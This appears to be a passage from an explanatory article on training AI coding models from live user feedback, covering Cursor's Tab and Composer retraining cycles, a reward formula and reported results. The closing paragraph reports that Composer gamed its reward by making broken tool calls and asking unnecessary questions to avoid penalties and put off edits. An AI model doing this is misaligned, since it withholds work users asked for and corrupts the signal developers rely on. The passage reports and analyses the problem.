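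OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published training runs that remove one change at a time, so how much user feedback contributed to the problem is unknown. Nothing in its account suggests that outdated feedback was the cause, and newer thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have had the same bias.

### Products retrained every few hours

Some developers now train on live use far more often than in Anthropic's weekly rounds. Tab, a model in the AI code editor Cursor, suggests code as a developer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions throughout the day and trains on which suggestions users accept or reject. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a summary of Cursor's method, gives a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrive evenly, 25 to 33 million come in during each cycle.

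Cursor says that every five hours it produces a new version of Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In each cycle, it turns billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version into rewards and uses them to update the weights.

| System | Source of the judgements | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' assistant | Crowdworkers' comparisons | About a week |
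| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Several rewards, with user ratings added in April 2025 | About ten weeks on average, for major updates |
| Cursor Composer | Users' reactions to the agent's work | About 5 hours |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours |

The intervals are short because the reward comes from users' reactions. A reward model can score any response that a new policy writes, so developers can make thousands of updates between rounds of labelling. But a user's reaction applies only to the suggestion that the user saw, so Cursor has to release the updated policy to find out how people react to its suggestions. Without a new release, every further update would train on older samples. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a news report on a Cursor post of March 2026, says that the five-hour cycle keeps Composer's data mostly on-policy. At these intervals,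 the two delays nearly merge, because users are judging responses from a policy that is only hours old.

Tab also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Training aims to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance exceeds a target $\tau$. A simple reward with this effect gives $1-\tau$ for an accepted suggestion, $-\tau$ for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

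$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above the target.

The Tab version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. The gain would then be mostly fewer interruptions, which is useful to programmers but isn't evidence that the model learned to write better code.

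Composer's reported gains are smaller. Users kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, according to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev. Cursor measured both the Tab and the Composer figures itself. The figures also track user behavior, which doesn't establish that the code was correct, since a programmer may keep an edit without noticing a bug in it.

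Composer also learned to game the reward. According to the same summary, it learned to make broken tool calls (faulty requests to the editor's functions) to avoid negative rewards, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Doing nothing is often the right choice for Tab, but a user who asks an agent for an edit wants it made. If an agent can avoid a penalty by not attempting the work, more recent feedback won't remove that incentive, so the developers have to notice the behaviour and change the reward.
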